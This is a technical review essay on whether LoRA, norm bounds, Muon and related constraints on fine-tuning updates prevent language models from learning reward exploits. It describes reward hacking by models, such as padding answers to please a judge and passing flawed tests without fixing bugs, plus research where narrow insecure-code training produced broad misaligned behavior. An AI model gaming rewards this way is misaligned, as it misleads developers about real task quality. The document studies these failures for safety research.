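LoRA is the standard way to fine-tune a large model on limited hardware, so many preference-trained models already have low-rank updates. The evidence gives little support to the idea that restricting an update to a few directions keeps a model from learning an exploit. In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 update is enough to teach the skills developers want, and an exploit may not need a higher rank.

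### How a low-rank update starts and grows

Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) point out in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* that LoRA's rank limit holds by construction, so ordinary optimizers can train its two thin matrices without an added constraint. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-8 update has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million.

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the update $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} A^\top B$ is zero and the model is exactly the reference model. The gradient for $A$ is proportional to $B$, so only $B$ changes in the first step. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix and $\eta$ the learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent gives

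$$\Delta W = -\eta \left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 A^\top A\, G$$

Full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, would give $-\eta G$. LoRA's first step is the same step filtered through $r$ random input directions.

The filter can also change outputs that full fine-tuning would leave alone. Take the two-neuron matrix $W_0$ with $r = \alpha = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $A = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose that full fine-tuning would change the first neuron from $(3, 0)$ to $(3, 0.1)$. LoRA changes it to $(3.048, 0.064)$. The neuron's output for the input $(1,0)$ rises from 3 to 3.048, whereas full fine-tuning would leave it at 3. If the gradient stays the same, later steps turn $A$ towards the second coordinate, and this side effect becomes a smaller share of the update.

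The factor $\alpha/r$ turns the update into an average of $r$ rank-one terms, multiplied by $\alpha$. Each term has the same expected first step, so the rank hardly affects the start of training. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports early learning curves so similar across ranks that the researchers suspected a bug.

The choice of layers matters more. The original LoRA method adapted only the query and value matrices in the attention layers. Thinking Machines got better results by adapting the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, even with about the same number of trainable parameters. The LoRA baseline in the RoPO experiments adapted only the query and value matrices, which may be one reason for its short answers and low win rate.

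### Rank 1 is enough to learn from rewards

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on math problems, with a reward for correct final answers. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems), tried a range of learning rates for each method, and compared the best results. LoRA at rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems, LoRA at several ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves and scores on held-out competition problems.

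The company had expected this result from an argument about information. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update from one answer is a direction multiplied by the answer's advantage. The direction is the one that would make the answer more likely, and it depends only on the model and the answer. Everything the update reveals about the reward function $R$ must therefore come from the advantage, which is a single number. If $g$ is the update, then

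$$I(g;\, R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{advantage})$$

The left side is the information that the update carries about $R$, given the earlier training history, and the right side is the entropy of the advantage. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, this entropy is about one bit.

The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it could supply at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could store about 6 million bits.

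Preference training uses finer scores than right or wrong, but this barely changes the conclusion. If a reward model's scores had 256 distinguishable levels, each answer would supply at most 8 bits, and the same run would supply at most 2.56 million bits. The argument covers only policy gradient methods with one reward per answer. DPO's updates can carry more information because they depend on the text of recorded answers as well as on which one the rater preferred.

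### An exploit needs little room too

Thinking Machines didn't study exploits, so this is an inference. A model learns an exploit the same way it learns a useful skill, from one reward number per answer. If a rank-1 update can improve mathematical reasoning, it can probably also produce a habit such as adding a summary to every answer, since picking one habit out of a thousand takes only 10 bits.

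Even much smaller updates can improve reasoning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which fixes the main singular directions of each pretrained matrix and trains only a few numbers that control how they mix. The paper reports that these updates, often smaller than a kilobyte, frequently performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning, but only with reinforcement learning and large models.

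Very small updates do protect against one kind of failure, which is overfitting to the training prompts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to prove limits on it. A simple textbook bound shows the idea. If $b$ bits describe the update, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training uses $n$ independent prompts, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

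$$\text{expected reward} \ge \text{training reward} - \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each take up 208 bits. With 10,000 prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, the reward on new prompts is at most 0.09 below the training reward. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters, the same formula allows a drop of about 41, so it gives no guarantee.

But the reward in this bound is the one the developers trained on. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the bound guarantees a high proxy reward on new prompts, and an exploit that raised the reward in training will keep raising it. Limiting capacity can stop a model from memorizing quirks of its training prompts, but it doesn't correct a reward that is wrong on every prompt.

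A direct test would vary the rank and measure both the proxy and the true reward throughout training. No published experiment appears to do this. The closest is *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), in which ranks 8, 16 and 32 made no consistent difference to an unwanted behavior that reinforcement learning amplified. Low-rank updates also haven't eliminated over-optimization as a research problem, since *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used LoRA for its fine-tuning.

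### Drift and collapse at different ranks

Low-rank updates could still help by limiting drift from the reference model. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) found that models trained with PPO and LoRA performed well even without the KL penalty, and described this as implicit regularization.

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, looked for an explanation. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage relative to the group's average reward. For a single layer with $k$ inputs, the paper derives the bound

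$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \mu e^{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{rk}\,\big(\|B_0\|\,\|\Delta A\| + \|A_0\|\,\|\Delta B\|\big)$$

up to terms that are small when the learning rate is small. $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting factors, $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the changes in them, and all norms are spectral. The bound grows with the rank $r$, and Rottman and colleagues identify the factor $\sqrt{r}$ as the mechanism by which low rank restrains drift.

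The factor of $\sqrt{r}$ is an artifact of the proof, which bounds the length of a matrix times a vector using the Frobenius norm, and then bounds the Frobenius norm by $\sqrt{r}$ times the spectral norm. The spectral norm bounds that length directly at any rank, so the proof works without $\sqrt{r}$. The remaining explicit dependence on rank comes from the size of the random starting matrices and is weak. With 2,048 inputs, the estimate for $\|A_0\|$ rises only from 47 at rank 4 to 57 at rank 128.

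The proof also leaves out the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ and assumes that $B$ starts with random entries, while LoRA normally starts it at zero. The final version of the bound exceeds $10^{280}$ at every rank tested when calculated with the learning rate and number of steps from the experiments, 2,048 inputs and outputs, and a gradient limit of 1. However, the paper presents the theorem as a source of intuition, not as a prediction for real models.

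The researchers trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps, at ranks from 4 to 128. KL divergence grew with rank in all three families, and was roughly ten times larger at ranks of 64 and above than at ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy changed little, with or without a KL penalty. The paper doesn't report how $\alpha$ varied with rank. If the ratio $\alpha/r$ was constant, higher-rank adapters also took larger steps, which could explain part of the growth in KL divergence.

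In the most striking comparison, the Gemma model trained with full fine-tuning ended with a reward of zero without a KL penalty and 3.0 with one. At rank 16, the reward was just under 4 with or without the penalty, and the KL divergence was about a tenth of the full fine-tuning level.

This collapse is not over-optimization, because the training reward fell, and the experiment had no separate measure of true reward. The learning rate may also be responsible. LoRA and full fine-tuning used the same rate, but Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so a rate that is safe for LoRA can be far too high for full fine-tuning. Each configuration was run only once.

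LoRA training can also collapse at high rank. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model trained with GRPO performed about equally well at low ranks, did worse at rank 64, and collapsed at rank 128 and above. The experiment used the same training recipe at every rank, whereas Thinking Machines chose the best learning rate for each rank and saw no collapse on a similar task. The collapsed adapters' updates were also concentrated in a small fraction of the available directions, so the nominal rank overstated how many directions the model used. A smaller experiment in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) found mean rewards between 0.824 and 0.844 at ranks from 8 to 128, with no collapse in 100 steps.

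### New directions in old matrices

Low-rank updates are small in rank, but they can disturb the pretrained structure in a way that full fine-tuning usually doesn't. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular directions of weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning made small changes to the existing directions. LoRA often added new ones with large singular values, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. A singular direction $y$ of the new matrix is an intruder if its cosine with every old singular direction $x_i$ is below a threshold:

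$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \epsilon$$

A concentrated update creates an intruder when it becomes large compared with the matrix it changes. The two-neuron matrix is too small to show this clearly, because every direction has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of the two axes. A larger example is a diagonal 100-by-100 matrix with singular values evenly spaced from 1 to 3, plus a rank-one update $t\,uu^\top$, where the unit vector $u$ has equal components along all 100 singular directions. When $t = 0.1$, each new singular direction has a cosine above 0.99 with an old one, but when $t = 10$, the new leading direction has a cosine of at most 0.11 with any old one.

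Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on code and math at ranks up to 256, but not in a math model at rank 2,048. They linked intruders to forgetting, which they measured as worse predictions on text like the pretraining data or lower scores on unrelated tasks. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting was 0.97 in a series of runs with RoBERTa, a smaller model, and 0.59 for Llama-2-7B.

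The researchers tested whether intruders cause forgetting by shrinking the largest intruder in each matrix after training and changing nothing else. In a Llama model fine-tuned on math, shrinking the intruders to 30 percent of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 percent. Shrinking pretrained directions with similar singular values increased forgetting, so the benefit was specific to intruders.

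Models trained with LoRA still forgot less than fully fine-tuned models in most single-task comparisons, even at equal accuracy on the new task. The exceptions were runs with high learning rates or poorly chosen scaling factors. When models learned six tasks in a row, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task began, those trained with LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than fully fine-tuned models, and the lowest ranks did worst. Developers who repeat preference training in rounds may face the same problem.

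All these models learned from examples rather than rewards. To test whether an exploit depends on intruder dimensions, one could likewise shrink them in a model that has learned the exploit, then measure both rewards.

### Shorter answers or slower training

The closest thing to a test of LoRA against a known exploit, padding, comes from work on rubric-based rewards. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions for 100 steps, with language models scoring the answers against written rubrics. They used three reward signals: a GPT-4o-mini judge, a DeepSeek judge, and a pair of judges whose strongest disagreements they filtered out. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a medical benchmark graded by GPT-4o-mini.

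The three signals led to scores of 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 with full fine-tuning, but all three led to 0.295 with rank-32 LoRA. The LoRA answers were two to four times shorter. The table compares the runs that used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The first score comes from 1,000 questions with answers cut off at 1,024 tokens, and the last from the full English test with a limit of 8,192.

| Training | Score, short limit | Mean length (characters) | Answers of 4,000 characters or more (%) | Score, long limit |
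|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2 | 0.257 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9 | 0.339 |
| LoRA | 0.295 | 1,629 | 1.4 | not reported |
| Full fine-tuning with a length penalty | 0.314 | 1,815 | 0.2 | not reported |

(The text of the paper gives different mean lengths, 2,930 characters for full fine-tuning and 1,058 for LoRA, but the direction is the same.)

LoRA removed the padding and matched full fine-tuning, but this tie may exist only on a test that penalizes length, because the short limit cut off many of the longer answers. The fully fine-tuned model gained 0.082 over the untrained model under the long limit, compared with 0.030 under the short one. A model trained with another judge scored 0.208 under the short limit, below the untrained model, and 0.322 under the long one. The score also isn't an independent measure of true reward, since GPT-4o-mini was both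 the training judge and the evaluator in these runs.

Liu and colleagues suggest that better reward signals didn't help because the adapter's capacity was the limit. This is unlikely, because the run supplied far less information than the adapter could hold. It scored 6,400 answers on scales of at most ten points, which supplies about 21,000 bits, while a rank-32 adapter for this model has tens of millions of parameters.

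Slow training is a better explanation. Both methods used the same learning rate, while Thinking Machines estimates that LoRA needs about 15 times the rate of full fine-tuning in runs this short. The training curves also show LoRA's reward rising more slowly. If LoRA was following the same training path more slowly, it would have learned less from every reward signal and padded its answers less. A length penalty kept answers almost as short and scored higher, although the score difference is within the margin of error.

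The same doubt applies to measurements of the weights. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that a LoRA run had moved the weights, relative to their size, about seven times less than a full fine-tuning run. However, the LoRA run was at step 100 on a 32-billion-parameter model, and the full run was at step 200 on a 14-billion-parameter model. If movement grew in proportion to the number of steps, the difference in steps alone would account for a factor of two. The LoRA run also left the embedding and output layers unchanged because it had no adapters there.

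Verma also tested the models on AIME, a hard math competition. Full fine-tuning of the 14-billion-parameter model reduced the share of correct answers from 0.458 to 0.222, a drop too large to be noise between repeated tests. A model of the same size scored 0.467 after LoRA training. But the LoRA model had again trained for only 100 steps, compared with 200 for the fully fine-tuned model, so the comparison can't show whether LoRA prevented the drop or the model hadn't trained long enough for it to appear.

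### When a narrow update spreads

In one setting, LoRA caused more unwanted behavior than full fine-tuning. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws. Earlier research had shown that such training can make a model misbehave on questions unrelated to code. With rank-32 LoRA, 3.4 percent of the instruction-tuned model's answers to open-ended questions were coherent and misaligned. With full fine-tuning, the share was 0.3 percent, which was not measurably higher than after training on secure code.

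The LoRA models fitted the training data better, so slow training can't explain this result. LoRA still caused broad misbehavior when it used the same learning rate and software as full fine-tuning. But the effect varied between runs and was absent in one of the five LoRA runs on the instruction-tuned model.

The misbehavior spread more at lower ranks. In a single series of runs, its rate was 10.4 percent at rank 1, 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64. The rank-1 model showed more of the broad misbehavior even though it wrote insecure code less often than the rank-64 model. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to how far each adapter trained, not to rank alone, since the rank-64 adapters also fitted the data better.

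They argue that a low-rank update has too little freedom to learn a separate solution for insecure code, so training strengthens the model's existing general tendency to misbehave. The first LoRA step on the two-neuron matrix had a similar side effect on a small scale, changing an output that full fine-tuning would have left the same.

The models imitated fixed, harmful examples and had no proxy reward to exploit, so this wasn't preference over-optimization. Their misbehavior on the open-ended questions came from how they generalized, since no score encouraged it there. The experiment still undermines the assumption that updates in fewer directions change behavior more narrowly. A model that learned an exploit through low-rank updates might likewise use it on prompts where it earns no reward, although nobody seems to have tested this.

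The result also depends on the model and the data. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed little broad misbehavior at any LoRA rank. When the training data was openly harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model produced broad misbehavior in about 22 percent of answers.

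## Keeping the update small: norm bounds and runs that barely change the weights

Unlike a low-rank constraint, which limits how many directions an update can use, a norm bound limits how far the update can move the weights. Norm bounds have reduced forgetting in supervised training, but no published experiment appears to have tested one directly against reward exploitation. Indirect evidence suggests that a small update isn't enough to prevent over-optimization. Reinforcement learning and DPO already leave the main structure of the weights almost unchanged, and DPO still over-optimizes.

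### What a cap on the total update allows

NB-LoRA, the method from *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*, sets a separate upper bound on each singular value of the weight update. The bounds are the diagonal entries of the diagonal matrix $S$ in its formula for the update, and they hold at any rank because of a matrix version of the inequality $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$.

Users can set all the ceilings to the same value, which caps the spectral norm, or fix their total and learn how to divide it during training, which caps the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). This choice could matter for exploits. Suppose one output of a two-neuron layer makes answers more useful and the other makes them longer. The proxy reward rises by 1 per unit change in the first weight and by 0.1 per unit change in the second, so its gradient is $\text{diag}(1, 0.1)$. The table shows which update raises the proxy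 reward most under a cap of 0.1.

| Norm with a cap of 0.1 | Change in the useful weight | Change in the padding weight |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Frobenius | 0.0995 | 0.00995 |
| Nuclear | 0.1 | 0 |

A spectral cap lets each direction reach the limit separately, so the weak incentive to pad produces as large a change as the strong incentive to be useful. A Frobenius cap divides the budget in proportion to the incentives. A nuclear cap gives everything to the strongest incentive, which would be a bad outcome if that incentive were padding. (The calculation assumes that the incentives stay the same as the weights change.)

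A tight formula also matters in practice. DeLoRA, an earlier method, caps the Frobenius norm but starts at the edge of its allowed set, which limits the updates it can reach. With a cap of 10, its updates only reached a norm of about 2.5, and NB-LoRA's accuracy was about 10 percent higher under the same cap.

### Less forgetting in an image classifier

The forgetting experiment used a vision transformer that could already sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The researchers adapted its query and value matrices to recognize house numbers, then retested it on ImageNet. LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA (a LoRA variant that starts from the main singular directions) all learned the new task well, but their ImageNet accuracy fell from around 80 percent to less than 10 percent. NB-LoRA also learned the new task and kept most of its ImageNet accuracy.

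The norm bound seems to do more than delay forgetting. NB-LoRA reached a better combination of old and new accuracy, the equivalent of a moved frontier. Stopping the unbounded methods early would not have given the same result, because they lost much of their ImageNet accuracy before they had finished learning house numbers.

There are two reasons for caution. First, most of the unbounded methods were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which defaulted to 0.005 for the adapters and 0.0005 for full fine-tuning, so LoRA might have caused less forgetting at a lower rate. Second, VeRA, which trains only scaling factors for fixed random matrices, balanced the two tasks well without an explicit norm bound, although NB-LoRA did better on both.

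The caps were also looser than they seem. The researchers capped the nuclear norm of the update at between 0.1 and 1.6 times that of the pretrained matrix. If a 768-by-768 matrix had singular values averaging 1, a ratio of 0.1 would allow the update's singular values to sum to about 77. A rank-16 update could then have 16 singular values of 4.8 each, nearly five times the pretrained average.

The language experiments measured accuracy on math and coding, and how well each method tolerated different learning rates, but not forgetting. With Llama-3-70B and a learning rate of 0.0005, LoRA training failed, while PiSSA scored 41.8 percent on grade-school math and NB-LoRA scored 83.3 percent. At a learning rate of 0.0001, LoRA scored 86.2 percent and NB-LoRA 85.4 percent. The cap therefore let NB-LoRA train well at the high learning rate, but made little difference at the better-chosen lower rate.

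All of these models learned from correct examples. In reward training, a cap would limit useful changes as well as exploits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* distinguishes a KL penalty, which constrains behavior directly, from a limit on how much an optimizer may edit a prompt, whose effect on behavior still needs testing. A cap on the weights is more like the edit limit. Ackermann and colleagues note that most earlier work on reward hacking limits updates with a KL penalty, which may explain why the corresponding experiment with a weight norm is missing.

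### Muon caps each step

Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits the spectral norm of each training step. If $G = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the gradient of the loss, written in terms of its singular directions and singular values, the ideal Muon step solves

$$\min_{\|\Delta W\|_{\text{spectral}} \le \eta} \langle G, \Delta W \rangle, \qquad \Delta W = -\eta\, U V^\top$$

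where $\langle G, \Delta W \rangle$ is the predicted change in the loss. The solution keeps the gradient's singular directions but replaces all its nonzero singular values with $\eta$. For the gradient $\text{diag}(1, 0.1)$, ordinary gradient descent changes the second weight a tenth as much as the first, while Muon changes both equally. So Muon makes the same choice at every step as the spectral cap in the table, and a weak incentive to pad gets a full-sized step.

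Real implementations approximate this. They apply the formula to a running average of gradients, estimate $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications, and rescale the result for each matrix. They also usually use another optimizer for some weights, such as the embeddings.

Muon's limit applies to each step, so it allows the total update to grow with the length of the run. Developers could turn it into a limit on the total by also shrinking the accumulated update slightly at each step. If each step multiplies the accumulated update by $1 - \eta\lambda$ before adding the Muon step, then

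$$\|\Delta W_{t+1}\| \le (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\|\Delta W_t\| + \eta \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|\Delta W_t\| \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

with all norms spectral and $\eta\lambda \le 1$. With $\lambda = 10$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the total can never exceed 0.1. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the weights towards zero instead of towards their pretrained values. It therefore limits the size of the weights but doesn't keep them near the reference model.

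### Constraining the weights themselves

Manifold methods keep the weight matrix in a chosen set throughout training. In *Modular Manifolds*, Thinking Machines combines Muon with a requirement that every singular value of the weight matrix equal one. Each step must stay within the spectral-norm limit and be tangent to the set, so that it changes the singular values as little as possible. A correction after each step then sets them back to exactly one.

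The two-by-two identity matrix shows how this works. The only steps along the set are small multiples of a 90-degree rotation, so a step of size 0.1 gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both singular values of this matrix are about 1.005. The correction divides the matrix by that number, which leaves a rotation of 5.7 degrees. Repeated steps can still add up to a large rotation.

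The essay reports a test of the method on a small image classifier trained from scratch, in runs of less than a minute each. Manifold Muon reached higher accuracy than AdamW, a standard optimizer. Applying the same constraint to a pretrained language model would be destructive, because it would first replace the singular values of the model's weight matrices with ones. For the matrix $W_0 = \text{diag}(3,1)$, that would erase the difference in strength between the two neurons. A better constraint for fine-tuning is to keep the Gram matrix of the pretrained weights fixed, as orthogonal updates do.

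### What the Muon experiment measured

Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, used Muon to train agents that repair software. The agents, built on MiniCPM5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, read a description of a bug, edited the code and ran commands over many turns. The reward was 1 if the final code passed all the required tests and 0 otherwise. Some tests checked that the bug was gone, and others checked that the rest of the program still worked.

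The highest success rates came from a recipe that combined Muon with several other changes, including penalties for long responses and failed commands. Success rates kept rising with this recipe but declined in several runs with the Adam optimizer. The recipe changed too many things to isolate the effect of Muon's step limit, and the published curves come from selected runs.

The paper didn't measure reward exploitation. Its success rate is the share of training attempts that passed the tests used to determine the reward, so an agent that learned to pass them without fixing the bug would have counted as successful. The proxy reward kept rising, which is desirable if the tests are reliable. If they are flawed, an optimizer that keeps raising the reward for longer might make over-optimization worse.

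### How little reinforcement learning changes the weights

Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of models already trained with reinforcement learning with those of models trained on example answers by supervised fine-tuning. Most of the reinforcement learning runs used automatically checked rewards, such as a reward for correctly answering a math problem.

The researchers measured how far the leading singular directions had turned, and how much the singular values had changed relative to their original size:

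$$\frac{\|\sigma(W) - \sigma(W_0)\|}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|}$$

Here $\sigma(W)$ is the list of $W$'s singular values. If training changed the singular values of $W_0$ from 3 and 1 to 3.1 and 0.9, this measure would be 0.045.

The paper examined three sets of models. The first was a Qwen3-8B model that went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The second was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained on rewards for more than 3,000 steps. The third was a pair of Qwen3-14B models with similar math scores, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning. In all three sets, reinforcement learning left the singular values nearly identical and turned the leading directions only slightly, while supervised fine-tuning changed both substantially more. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give averages.

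It does give exact figures for the share of weights that stayed the same in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised, math and code | 0.6 |
| The resulting 8B model | Reinforcement learning, math and code | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised, math | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning, math | 68.3 |
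| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, mixed tasks | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning, math | 91.7 |

Many of the "unchanged" weights probably received updates that were too small to store. Just above 1, the format can only represent numbers in steps of 0.0078, so a change of 0.003 is lost in rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The figures are therefore better evidence of small updates than of updates confined to a few weights.

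The larger updates tended to fall in similar places across runs. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs with different data and algorithms in one block of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For any two runs, an average of 55 to 60 percent of the weights changed by at least one were changed by both, depending on the matrix, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. The changes also tended to fall outside the "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix.

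To test whether this preference matters, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different sets of weights frozen. After 320 steps, it averaged 57.4 percent on four math benchmarks when all weights could change, 53.8 percent when only the principal half could, and 55.4 percent when only the other half could. KL divergence rose most slowly in the principal-only run. That run reached 55.4 percent by step 500, so restricting updates to the principal half seems to have slowed both drift and learning.

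Zhu and colleagues attribute the small spectral changes to a KL limit on each step combined with the geometry of the pretrained model. But a limit on each step doesn't guarantee a small total change, as their DAPO run showed. Differences in learning rate or in the number of updates could also explain part of the contrast with supervised fine-tuning. The paper compares two 14-billion-parameter models matched on math performance, but it doesn't describe matching them on these settings.

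### Scrambling a layer without changing its output

To test whether pretrained geometry causes the pattern, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training. They rotated the value and output matrices in both layers, and in one they also shuffled the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. The changes canceled out, so each layer still computed the same function. They then compared the weights that changed during training with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers but stayed high in the untouched ones.

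The paper calls this strong causal evidence that pretrained geometry steers the updates. It's weaker than that, because a rotation also moves the same functional change to different entries of the matrix. Suppose that ordinary training adds 0.1 to one weight:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{becomes} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.071 & -0.071 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

after a 45-degree rotation of the columns. The update has the same effect on the layer's function, but it now changes two entries instead of one. Shuffling the heads has a simpler effect, since it moves the updates along with the heads. The overlap would therefore fall even if training had made exactly the same functional changes in both runs.

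The rotations also didn't change the singular values of the altered matrices. So the test shows that where the updates occur depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights. It doesn't show that scrambling makes reinforcement learning change the singular values more, which would be more relevant to a geometric defense.

### PiSSA under reinforcement learning

PiSSA starts training in the main directions of each pretrained matrix. It splits the matrix in two, trains the part with the largest singular values and freezes the rest. For $W_0$ at rank one, it would train $\text{diag}(3, 0)$ and freeze $\text{diag}(0, 1)$.

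Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA on math problems for 200 steps, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model at ranks 8, 32 and 64 and three learning rates. They also ran a smaller comparison with Llama-3.2-3B. PiSSA had no clear advantage in any setting, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed early while LoRA stayed more stable. They conclude that reinforcement learning works badly when it has to change the main directions.

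Another possible reason is that, at the same learning rate, each step can change the weights much more in PiSSA than in LoRA. The two factors of PiSSA's rank-one part of $W_0$ each have a leading entry of about 1.73, and adding 0.01 to both entries raises their product by 0.035. LoRA starts with one factor at zero. If the other factor's entry were 0.5, the same additions would raise the product by only 0.005.

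Later results make the explanation based on main directions look incomplete. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with several adapters and averaged its scores on six math benchmarks. The average was 41.0 before training, 42.8 after LoRA and 0.2 after PiSSA. But it also fell to 18.0 after MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest singular values and so targets the directions that reinforcement learning supposedly prefers. Avoiding the main directions therefore didn't prevent a large drop, though the choice of directions may still matter, since PiSSA did much worse than MiLoRA.

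PiSSA worked normally in the supervised experiments by Kang and colleagues, averaging 40.3 against LoRA's 37.9. Its failure under reinforcement learning isn't over-optimization, because a model that gets nearly every problem wrong earns almost no proxy reward.

### Stable spectra after DPO and SimPO

Zhu and colleagues also examined two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on preferences, one with DPO and one with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model. In both, the singular values barely changed and the leading directions rotated only slightly.

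The summarization experiments by Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO over-optimizes. They didn't include SimPO, but the survey by Wang and colleagues concludes that this family of methods generally over-optimizes when KL divergence is high. If ordinary DPO already preserves the spectrum, then preserving it is not sufficient protection against over-optimization.

However, Zhu and colleagues measured only the weights of these two models, so we can't tell from their results whether either model was over-optimized while its spectrum stayed stable. The earlier 90-degree rotation of $W_0$ still supports the conclusion by linear algebra alone. We also don't know how often real preference training causes over-optimization with so little change in the spectrum.

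SimPO's result also raises doubts about the explanation based on KL-limited reinforcement learning steps. That explanation doesn't directly apply to SimPO, because its loss has no KL term and it trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, not on answers the model writes during training. A low learning rate or a short run could keep the spectrum stable under any of these methods.

The findings may seem to conflict with RoPO's, since Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised hyperspherical energy. But energy is very sensitive to neurons that are almost parallel, while the leading singular values and directions hardly depend on small differences between them. Suppose two neurons of length one are 1 degree apart and training brings them to 0.5 degrees:

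| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspherical energy | 115 | 229 |
| Largest singular value | 1.41416 | 1.41420 |
| Smallest singular value | 0.0123 | 0.0062 |

The energy doubles, although the update has a norm of only 0.009 and turns the leading input direction by 0.25 degrees. Almost all of the change is in the smallest singular value. A comparison of leading directions would not show this change, and the two groups measured different models, so both findings can be correct.

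They also suggest that stable singular values don't explain RoPO's advantage over DPO, because DPO seems to keep them nearly stable anyway.

### Equal size, unequal damage

Even a strict limit on the size of an update does not restrict its direction. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, added random low-rank matrices to Qwen3-0.6B and measured how much worse it became at predicting ordinary text. The damage depended on the Frobenius norm of the matrices and not on their rank, which ranged from 4 to 256. Matrices with norms below a threshold did little harm.

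With trained LoRA updates, forgetting still depended on the norm, but it also depended on the rank. These updates also overlapped with the leading direction of the pretrained value matrices more than random updates would, especially at ranks 8 and 32. Koubbi and colleagues suggest that training tends to change the weights in directions the model is sensitive to, so forgetting can grow even at a fixed Frobenius norm.

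Their mathematical model of attention shows why direction matters. Its long-run behavior depends on the leading direction of the value matrix. If that matrix is $W_0$, these two updates both have a Frobenius norm of 0.5:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.354 \\ 0.354 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The update on the left strengthens the leading direction without turning it, while the one on the right turns it by 9.7 degrees. This settles the point for the simplified model, but it remains a plausible interpretation for trained language models because the experiments didn't compare trained updates with equal norms and different directions.

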